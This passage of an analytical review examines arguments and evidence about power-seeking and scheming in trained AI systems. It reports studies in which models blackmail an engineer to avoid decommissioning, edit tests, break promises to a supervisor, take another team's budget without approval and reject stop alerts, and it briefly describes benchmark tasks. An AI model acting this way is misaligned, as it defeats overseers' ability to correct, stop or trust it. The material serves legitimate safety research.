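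Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method has to be able to train agents for many different tasks. They expect different rewards to give agents different internal goals, and predict that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. It is plausible that useful methods are retargetable, but this is very little evidence about which settings developers will choose. A prediction about most settings may therefore not hold for the ones they use.

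### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned a goal. They represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the developers used in training.

The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each state it visited during training has the highest expected reward. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with what the agent does. In one experiment, an agent trained this way ignored the coin and went to the end of the level when researchers put the coin somewhere else.

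Suppose the agent now reaches a new state, where it can shut down or continue. It can't get from there to any state it visited in training, and the shutdown state is new as well. The argument goes like this:

1. Take a compatible goal that makes shutdown strictly the best choice. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, so it collects that reward once. If it continues, it can go to a *recurrent* state, one that it can keep returning to, and collect the reward there again and again.
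2. If the agent cares enough about the future, its discounted visits to the recurrent state add up to more than one. Since shutdown is still the better choice, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward at the recurrent state.
3. Swap the two rewards. The higher reward is now at the recurrent state, so continuing is better than shutting down.
4. The swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training. The new goal therefore fits the training just as well as the old one.
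5. If there are *n* suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that favour continuing, and no partner appears twice.

Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will avoid shutdown for a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set. As before, this bound counts ties in favour of continuing. To turn this share into a probability, they assume that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the set. They call this a simplifying assumption and ask for research on how likely it is to hold.

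Multiplying a compatible reward function by any positive number gives another compatible one, so the set of compatible functions is unbounded and has no ordinary uniform distribution. The assumption therefore cannot hold literally. But the argument still works under the weaker assumption that, given everything the agent has learned about the training states, rearranging the rewards of the new states does not change any probabilities.

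This weaker condition is still very strong, because it means that nothing in the agent's training makes any new state more likely than another to have a high reward. An untrained agent with random goals would have the same share, *n*/(*n* + 1), so in this model training makes no difference to the agent's choice. The same thing happened with the ravens when every colouring was equally likely. The CoinRun set also contains goals that reward the coin in every training level and a random patch of floor in every other level. These goals far outnumber the sensible ones, but the agent in the experiment went to the end of the level.

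Suppose developers switch an agent off a thousand times in training and reward it each time for allowing this. Ideally, the agent would learn something about being switched off. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires the shutdown state to be new. If every shutdown leads to the same state, the agent has visited that state in training, and swapping the state's reward might no longer give a compatible goal.

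The theorem also depends on whether the agent receives the reward for shutting down once or at every step. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can move straight to a recurrent state and stay there, its discounted visits to that state add up to 10. When the shutdown reward is received only once, the agent shuts down only if that reward is more than ten times the recurrent state's reward. With one such state and IID uniform rewards, this is true for only 5% of goals. It would be true for half of them if the agent received the shutdown reward at every step, as it does in terminal states in the model by Turner and colleagues.

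Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Suppose instead that every reward is between −1 and −0.5. Continuing forever then gives the agent a return of at most −5, and shutting down gives at least −1, so shutdown is better under every one of these goals. Adding the same number to every reward changes no choices in many models, but it can reverse them here because shutdown stops the rewards.

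The theorem requires that the agent can't return to any training state. If a state includes everything the agent observes, almost every situation outside training is new in some detail. The theorem could then apply to situations that closely resemble training, where the assumption that new states have random rewards is least plausible. Thorstad (2026) argues that goals become less likely to generalise badly as capable systems train in a wider range of environments, and that many known failures involve very simple systems. Thorstad's evidence is thin, since it includes asking GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests they open, and a system can answer that correctly but behave differently when it acts.

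### Fewer assumptions or better predictions

Tarsney (2025) takes the opposite approach, keeping the assumption that agents choose perfectly and deriving what follows from ignorance of their goals. Tarsney argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis is meant to cover a wide range of both. By that standard, a theorem about one kind of shutdown after one kind of training can't offer much support.

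In the 2024 paper, Thorstad makes nearly the opposite objection, that the power-seeking theorems assume too little about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what is likely given the choices designers will make, and a result that leaves those choices out shows at most that designers need to use some judgment. Both objections are reasonable because they concern different questions. A theorem with few assumptions is better evidence about possible goals in general, but a prediction about trained systems needs assumptions about training. Krakovna and Kramar take a step towards such a prediction, but they represent training only by the goals it rules out and don't say which of the remaining goals it favours.

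### Turner's later assessment

Turner no longer regards the theorems as good evidence about real systems. In the 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and estimated a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote of having misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote, Turner lists both of Turner's own papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments".

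One reason is that a count of reward functions may not be a count of goals. In the most useful modern training methods, according to Turner, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters, which gives no reason to expect the trained network to seek reward. In a post announcing his paper with Tadepalli, Turner says that the first paper makes the mistake of confusing reward functions with goals "super strongly" and that the newer one makes it less. Krakovna and Kramar mostly avoid the mistake because they allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward.

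The other reason applies to all three papers. Turner argues that even if more of the possible systems are of a certain kind, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce one. The post mainly criticises a different inference of this form, the argument that AI systems will probably become *schemers* that pretend to share our aims while pursuing their own. Turner thinks a sound version would require estimating how many of a network's parameter settings lead to scheming, which is much harder than counting possible behaviours. Drawing a goal uniformly from all those compatible with training has the same weakness.

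Several people who replied to the post thought it dismissed too much. One argued that a system such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves, does maximize its reward if it searches enough. Turner answered that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its trained network, which may value something that was only correlated with reward in the past. If future systems rely more on search, the assumption of optimal choice will fit them better, but we won't be able to infer their objective from that.

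Another commenter asked about training a powerful system for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, since a system trained for agency may well acquire it. The post explicitly excludes such training and covers systems that learn mainly by predicting text and then receive light training on human feedback. A different commenter doubted that "light" still described the training of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

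One reader was confused about why Turner had called the theorems counting arguments, since power-seeking seemed to come from the pressure to achieve a goal. The theorems involve both counting and that pressure. For any one goal, a capable agent avoids shutdown if it can do better by staying on. The count is needed only for the claim that staying on is better under most goals. Turner's criticism is a reason not to use the count to predict what goals a trained system will have, but it doesn't affect what a system with a particular goal has reason to do. In the post announcing the second paper, Turner still considers the results informative about the incentives of decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds or paperclips their decisions lead to.

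## Whether training resembles a random draw

A majority of possible goals becomes a majority of trained systems only if training works something like a random draw. We can say what this would take by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(goal | training) = P(goal) × P(training | goal) / P(training)

P(goal) is the goal's *prior weight*, or how likely the training method is to produce it before we consider the training data. P(training | goal) is its *fit*, or how likely an agent with that goal would be to behave in the way training rewards. Dividing by P(training) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The prior weights represent the method's *inductive bias*, which is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

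In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Suppose that "reach the end" has three times the prior weight of "reach the coin". If the coin is always at the end, both goals fit the training rewards perfectly, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 in favor of the end however long training lasts. Suppose the developers then add levels with the coin somewhere else, and that in each, an agent that wants to reach the end is half as likely as one that wants the coin to do what training rewards. After two such levels the odds are 3 to 4, and after ten they are 3 to 1,024.

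Krakovna and Kramar assume a uniform draw from the goals compatible with training, which amounts to assuming that every goal fits either perfectly or not at all and that all prior weights are equal. The formula simplifies real training, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps whose order can affect the result. But the formula does show why the number of compatible goals isn't enough to predict the result. If a million goals fit the training and only one is harmless, the harmless one is still the most likely result if its prior weight is greater than that of the others combined.

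### Counting schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether AI systems will become schemers, performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The worry is a form of instrumental convergence. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time has a reason to perform well if this keeps its developers from changing its goal and gives it more power later. The same is true of a system that wants staples, or happiness. The counting argument for expecting schemers goes like this:

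1. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward. If its developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. So, among the systems that would get a high reward, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers.
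4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith notes that "more" has to refer to a measure. In terms of Bayes' rule, the argument is that schemers' goals fit the training as well as the intended goal does, so the data can't reduce their share. The conclusion then depends entirely on the prior weights.

Carlsmith doubts that training treats all these systems alike. In Carlsmith's example, Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may still have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he may prefer the food. Carlsmith therefore puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training won't produce one. Carlsmith admits that this version isn't especially principled. After considering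 many other arguments, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and has had standard training.

Training could rule out scheming even if a huge majority of goals lead to it. Carlsmith imagines that 2<sup>100</sup> goals lead to scheming for every one that doesn't, and that each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the majority, and a large training run may have more than a million. But this works only if something in training selects against schemers. Carlsmith suggests that it might be the extra reasoning they need to work out why they should cooperate and to watch for a chance to stop. If schemers perform as well in training as the alternatives despite that reasoning, no number of steps will remove them.

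### The same argument for overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always *overfit*, meaning they do well on training examples but badly on new ones. There are "more" networks that overfit, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.

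Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions from problems to sums get all 992 training problems right. Nearly all of them give essentially random answers to the remaining problems. A uniform draw from these functions would almost certainly produce a network that couldn't add, but the trained networks do generalise to new problems.

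Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but got less than 53% of new ones right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new ones right. It avoided the bad networks even though they are often quite close to the good one.

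This is a strong objection to the strict counting argument, because it shows that a property can belong to nearly all the functions that fit the data but to hardly any trained networks. But Belrose and Pope also put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. We also know that networks rarely overfit badly from testing them on new examples, and a schemer would try to pass such tests.

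To get a low probability of scheming, Belrose and Pope need evidence that inductive bias works against it, and they only sketch that evidence briefly. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. This argument is less convincing now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little in response to small changes in input, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

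### Counting networks instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defends a corrected count, which counts settings of a network's *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than functions. Many different settings can compute the same function. Hubinger argues that simpler functions have more such settings, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

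Suppose a toy network has ten on/off switches instead of parameters. One function requires two of the switches in particular positions, and the other eight can be in any position, so 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 settings compute it. Another function requires all ten in particular positions, so only one setting computes it. Each function counts once in a list of functions, but a random draw of settings is 256 times as likely to produce the first.

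A critic in the same discussion asks what counting still contributes if we weight everything by simplicity. After a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time, even though almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong. The reply was that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability. That is correct, but a defender of the counting argument then has to show that schemers' goals have a large combined weight, not just that there are many of them, and nobody has measured that weight.

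Another commenter argues that weighting by simplicity may favour schemers anyway. Specifying "the goal is helpfulness" takes a longer description than writing "the goal is" and letting the system fill the gap with whatever random data happen to be there. The shorter description gives the system a random goal, and a system capable enough to scheme will perform well in training whatever that goal is. On this argument, a simplicity bias would produce a random draw of goals. But the argument assumes that the system stores its goal in a separate slot and that the rest of the system would pursue anything in the slot equally well.

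Belrose and Pope doubt that networks work like this. They think a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its task never requires, so training a network for particular tasks tends not to produce such a system. They see a goal as mostly a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, so there may be no separate set of goals to count.

An argument that counts parameter settings also needs to account for how training selects among them. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, expects that of all the possible settings of an enormous network that would produce a superintelligent system, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce a friendly one. The post's author replies by comparing this to all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. The author expects that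 hardly any of these organisms would have legs, and that most would be blobs of brain. But evolution produces legs quite easily, because they help animals survive. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train systems.

### Simple functions and simple goals

Some experimental evidence suggests that prior weights favour simple functions. Carlsmith summarises work by Mingard and colleagues, who treat ordinary training as approximately Bayesian. One experiment used a network that turns a list of on/off inputs into a single on/off output. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 possible lists and therefore 2<sup>128</sup> functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If all functions were equally likely, setting the parameters at random would almost never produce the one that always outputs "off". In the experiment,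 simpler functions had higher probabilities before any training. The measure of simplicity was based on how much a standard data compression method can shorten a description of the function.

Mingard connects this to a theorem relating a function's probability to the length of its shortest description. Carlsmith suspects the theorem is close to trivial, because one can give the more likely functions shorter descriptions under any distribution. The experiment is more informative because its measure of simplicity doesn't depend on the network's own probabilities.

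This is evidence against a uniform draw over functions, but we can infer much less from it about goals. A function in the experiment covers every possible input, so it fully describes the network's behaviour. But two AI systems can behave identically throughout training and still have different goals, and we can't determine which goal is simpler by measuring their behaviour in training.

Carlsmith also thinks that a simple goal saves a network very little capacity. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a millionth of its capacity on average. A schemer can't save even that much, because it has to represent what its developers want in order to give it to them. It could save capacity only in how it connects one concept rather than another to its motivation. Carlsmith guesses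 that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning would outweigh this saving.

A bias towards simple functions might not extend to goals. Such a bias may help networks because real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a simple function is more likely to be correct on new examples. Carlsmith points out that this reason applies less readily to goals, because there is no correct goal for the network to learn unless some form of moral realism is true. Even if simple goals do have more prior weight, the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the developers intended.

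### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's example of helping or robbing an old lady also concerns prior weight and fit. Thorstad suggests reading claims about "most" rearrangements as claims about luck. On this reading, an agent that lets people switch it off was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many rearranged sets of values that favour staying on. Thorstad replies that someone who would rather help the old lady isn't lucky in this way, since even different parents, genes and schooling would probably not have reversed those values. Few people start life with a strong tendency towards values that put a crime first, and such values fit a normal upbringing very badly, so the number of such rearrangements hardly matters.

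Thorstad extends this to AI, arguing that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity. This is less convincing than the example about people, because a system can know what is right without wanting to do it. The schemers in Carlsmith's argument, for example, know what their developers want.

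The old lady is also an easy case because a child who wanted to rob people would sooner or later behave differently from one who wanted to help them, and the parents could respond. By contrast, swapping the values of the coin and the end of the level would not change what an agent does in CoinRun's original training levels. So Thorstad's objection works well against rearrangements that would have changed the agent's behaviour in training, but for the others we have to rely on prior weight alone.

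*Goal misgeneralization* happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. CoinRun is the best-known example, and Thorstad describes two others. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, so it chopped them down as fast as it could, which caused deforestation in new environments.

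These cases show that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its performance in training looks fine. But each wrong goal is closely related to the intended one. The agents valued keys, fast chopping and the ends of levels, all of which had been correlated with reward in training. None learned one of the far more numerous goals that fit the training and are random elsewhere. The errors are therefore evidence against a uniform draw, as well as against the assumption that systems learn what their developers intend.

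The CoinRun error was also easy to correct. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough. The agent could have learned some strange goal that also fit those levels, but it learned to go to the coin. This fix requires that developers know which goals they need to separate and can create situations that separate them.

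### Doing what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, the goal of doing what the developers intend is especially hard to separate from the goal of doing what the *grader*, the automated process that scores a system's outputs, will reward. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested what happens when they conflict. They used versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The test had three steps:

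1. They trained one copy of a version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. According to these documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

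The researchers didn't simply describe the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might not have believed it or might have recognised a test. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users often still seemed to favour the grader.

The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Its behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

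Another test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its word and completing its work. It broke the promise this often:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

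In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The model's beliefs about the two parties made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models in a way that led them to edit the tests meant to check their code. On short programming tasks, the original version of one model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 points, while the version that cheats shifted by 86. For the other model, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

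So reinforcement learning can make a system more likely to have the unintended goal of doing what the grader rewards, or something that works like one. Doing what the grader rewards gets as much reward as doing what the developers intend when the grader is right, and more when the grader makes a mistake. A uniform draw from all possible goals would hardly ever produce a system that cares about graders.

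The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The test also measures only whether beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, as a schemer would. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these motives, so their results don't settle how likely schemers are.

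### What a model learns before alignment training

If several goals fit a system's training equally well, which one it learns depends on their prior weights, which developers can change. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models first on documents about a specification of how a model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications.

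Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report related experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They then trained it further on different sets of examples:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
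|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it behaves well and usually explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |

The assistant behaves well in all of these examples, but the ones that include its reasons worked much better. Examples in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through worked better still. About 3 million words and word fragments of this advice improved the results as much as roughly 85 million from situations like those in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to match Anthropic's description of its intended character, the rate was 19%.

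Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training didn't cover situations like these, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes many science fiction stories about AIs that behave badly. Two of their findings support this explanation. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail.

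If this is right, the prior weights come largely from what people have written about AIs and each other. That is very different from an even spread over possible goals, but it isn't necessarily safer, since a model can learn from stories that AIs resist being switched off.

The transcripts also show instrumental reasoning of the kind Omohundro described. In one scenario, a model assigned the goal of serving American interests learns that an engineer is about to decommission it. Before the additional training, a model that chose blackmail reasoned that it couldn't serve American interests once decommissioned. After the training on advice, a model with the same goal considered blackmail, rejected it as unethical and accepted the decision. Decommissioning would still have prevented it from pursuing its assigned goal, but that goal was no longer the only thing affecting its choice.

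These experiments measure behaviour in a limited range of situations, and good behaviour there may not extend to others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, and its rate of blackmail in the tests fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those it was trained on, it still misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods instead.

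## The tasks developers want done

People use AI systems for particular jobs, such as fixing software or answering customers' questions, and few possible goals correspond to a job that anyone wants done. Ngo argues in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* that Bostrom's thesis covers the final goals an AI system could have, but that we need to know which goals are likely to arise in the systems people build. In an analogy Ngo borrows from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, almost all the possible ways to put a car together leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer very little from this about the cars on the road.

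Ngo expects developers to reward a system during training for following commands in ordinary language, and then to give it such commands after deployment. If the training works, the system's goal at any moment is to carry out its current command sensibly. The relevant measure over goals then weights each kind of task by how often people assign it. "Most goals favour gathering resources" would mean that gathering resources helps with most of the tasks people assign.

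This measure can differ from a measure over possible goals in either direction. If 90% of random goals favoured staying on, but people used AI only for errands that take a minute, the thesis would hold for most possible goals but matter little for the useful ones. It could also fail for most possible goals but hold for most useful ones, for instance if people mainly asked AI systems to run companies. Garfinkel's analogy allows for both, since steering wheels are rare among possible cars but nearly universal among real ones.

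### Fetching milk and curing cancer

In Gallow's example, an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop to gather resources or improve its own mind.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Thorstad quotes, imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it reads all the biomedical literature and proposes millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

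Both tasks call for speed, but preparation delays the milk and can bring the cure forward. Suppose a day's preparation would double an agent's speed. A 20-minute errand would then take a day and 10 minutes, while a ten-year research project would take five years and a day. In general, if a job would take time *T* and preparation lasting *d* would multiply the agent's speed by *s*, preparing first is quicker when

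*d* < *T*(1 − 1/*s*)

So length is one feature of a task that makes extra resources worth getting. At least four features matter:

- *Scale.* The bigger the job, the more preparation it can repay.
- *No finishing point.* Fetching milk ends at the customer's door, but a company can always make more profit. An agent with an endless task loses something whenever someone switches it off.
- *General-purpose inputs.* Money, computing power and influence help with many jobs, but a piano tuner with ten times the money tunes a piano in about the same time.
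- *Few stated limits.* Russell's command doesn't mention consent or safety, so nothing in its wording rules out using people as test subjects.

Three assignments differ on all four:

| | Fix a software bug | Run a business | Carry out a research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Usually small | Can keep growing | Large |
| Finishing point | The program works | None | An answer, perhaps decades away |
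| General-purpose inputs that help | Some computing time and access to files | Money, staff, influence | Money, computing power, laboratories |
| Usual limits | Leave unrelated code alone | Laws, budgets, the owners' instructions | Budgets, ethics and safety rules |

An agent that is fixing a bug has a reason to keep running until the program works, and more access to the computer may help it. After that, being shut down doesn't interfere with its goal. An agent that runs a business for profit never finishes its task, and it can use its profits to make more money. The research programme falls between these two because it could end, but it may need years of funding first.

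Small changes in wording can alter these features. "Keep this program free of bugs" has no end point. "Test these three compounds by March for under $10,000" makes a research task small, finite and limited.

As with the stick of gum, a finishing point may not stop a perfect maximizer from seeking more resources, because it could use them to make success slightly more certain. In the comments on the post, Ngo replies to the commenter who cited putting one strawberry on a plate as a goal that only looked harmless. In Ngo's view, the example shows only that we can't write such a goal as a simple utility function and safely code it into a superintelligent maximizer. Nobody knows how to code a simple utility function into such a system either, and people have limited goals all the time.

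The commenter answers with a story in which you wake up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet, where some slow and careless aliens tell you to put a berry on a plate. You could easily overpower them and rescue everyone back on Earth, so you ignore the berry. The story shows that the task an agent is assigned may not be among the things it wants, so the mix of tasks people assign is a good measure over goals only if agents adopt those tasks as their goals. It doesn't show that wanting only a berry on a plate is dangerous, because the person in the story wants many other things.

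### Limits that nobody states

Real instructions also carry unstated limits. Someone who asks for milk as soon as possible doesn't want the driver to run red lights. According to Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whose 2023 work Thorstad cites, language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit badly worded goals.

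Older examples of such exploitation often involve agents that had only a score to guide them. One agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by their requests. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it replied that it would not, because it would aim to end suffering and save lives.

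If models act on limits like these, Russell's command and many others are much narrower tasks than their wording suggests. This is a good answer to the worry that a capable system would take its instructions literally because it didn't understand what was meant.

But, like the schemers Carlsmith describes, a system can understand a limit without being motivated to respect it. Another commenter on Ngo's post points out that no mechanism common to all AI designs turns the goals a system can model into goals it holds. Neither Thorstad's question about tumours nor the one about keys and chests can settle whether a system that understands a limit will respect it, and the atrocity was also named in the tumour question. A better test would give a model a task, a limit and a reason to cross that limit.

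### Rates of instrumental behaviour

Several groups have measured how often language models show instrumental behaviour across a set of tasks. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 handwritten tasks that test for evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The model responds to each task, and a second model judges whether the response shows the behaviour being tested.

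Some of the tasks come close to asking for the behaviour they test for. In one, the model is organising a conference on climate change and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the model manages a project that has fallen behind, for a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model.

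Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the 76 tasks to 16 versions of the language model OLMo 3, which its developers had released from successive points in its training. The first version, which had learned from example answers, showed instrumental behaviour in 25% of tasks. The rate rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12% by the end.

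The tasks stayed the same, so they can't explain the change. The exact rates are less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell overall, from 36% to 22%.

Small additions to the tasks can matter even more than training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) found that one model's rate on InstrumentalEval was 82% when a short added instruction put finishing the task first, and 3% when the instruction instead called for openness and obedience to human overrides.

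Two newer tests give models real work on a computer. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put models in charge of an isolated Linux machine and gave them ten jobs in a row, such as setting up remote logins or creating a user account. They chose jobs that a model could finish without seeking power but where extra power might look useful. For example, while creating the account, a model could also give itself full control of the machine.

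A judge checked 2,800 jobs for self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, unauthorised changes to the environment and concealment. It flagged 51, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all jobs. In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the model was instructed to seek power, so it can recognise at least the obvious cases.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent is supposed to scale the service down or request an extension, but it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program then checks the state of the computer to determine whether the agent took the shortcut. The models took the shortcut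 in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%.

| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SysAdmin* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 1.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 | 0.8% each |
| | GPT-5 mini | 0.3% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 0% |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Gemini 3 Flash | 17.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% |
| | Six other models | At most 6.5% each |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

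The power-seeking rates depend heavily on which behaviours count. During some jobs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work. The alert included a code the model had seen in its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Resisting an order to stop is a standard example of instrumental behaviour, but the researchers recorded it separately and left it out of the power-seeking rates. Opus said it suspected an impostor because the alert arrived as a user message rather than through the system channel. The suspicion had some basis, and the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation.

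Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate may be too high for the opposite reason. It could see the names of the remaining jobs and often started on them without waiting for instructions, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion rather than strategy.

*Instrumental Choices* also provides some evidence about whether models obey limits they have seen. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and confirmed in 83 that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of those 83, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limit, before crossing it. When the official procedure in the budget task failed, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, but reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

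These cases give reason to doubt that a model will respect a limit just because it has read it, although opening a document doesn't prove that the model understood it. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did stating the limit in the prompt or giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

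### Why a rate describes the test

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each task in eight versions, which changed one condition at a time. Six of them had these rates:

| Version of the task | Share of attempts with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same as the first, but with vague rules | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
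| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

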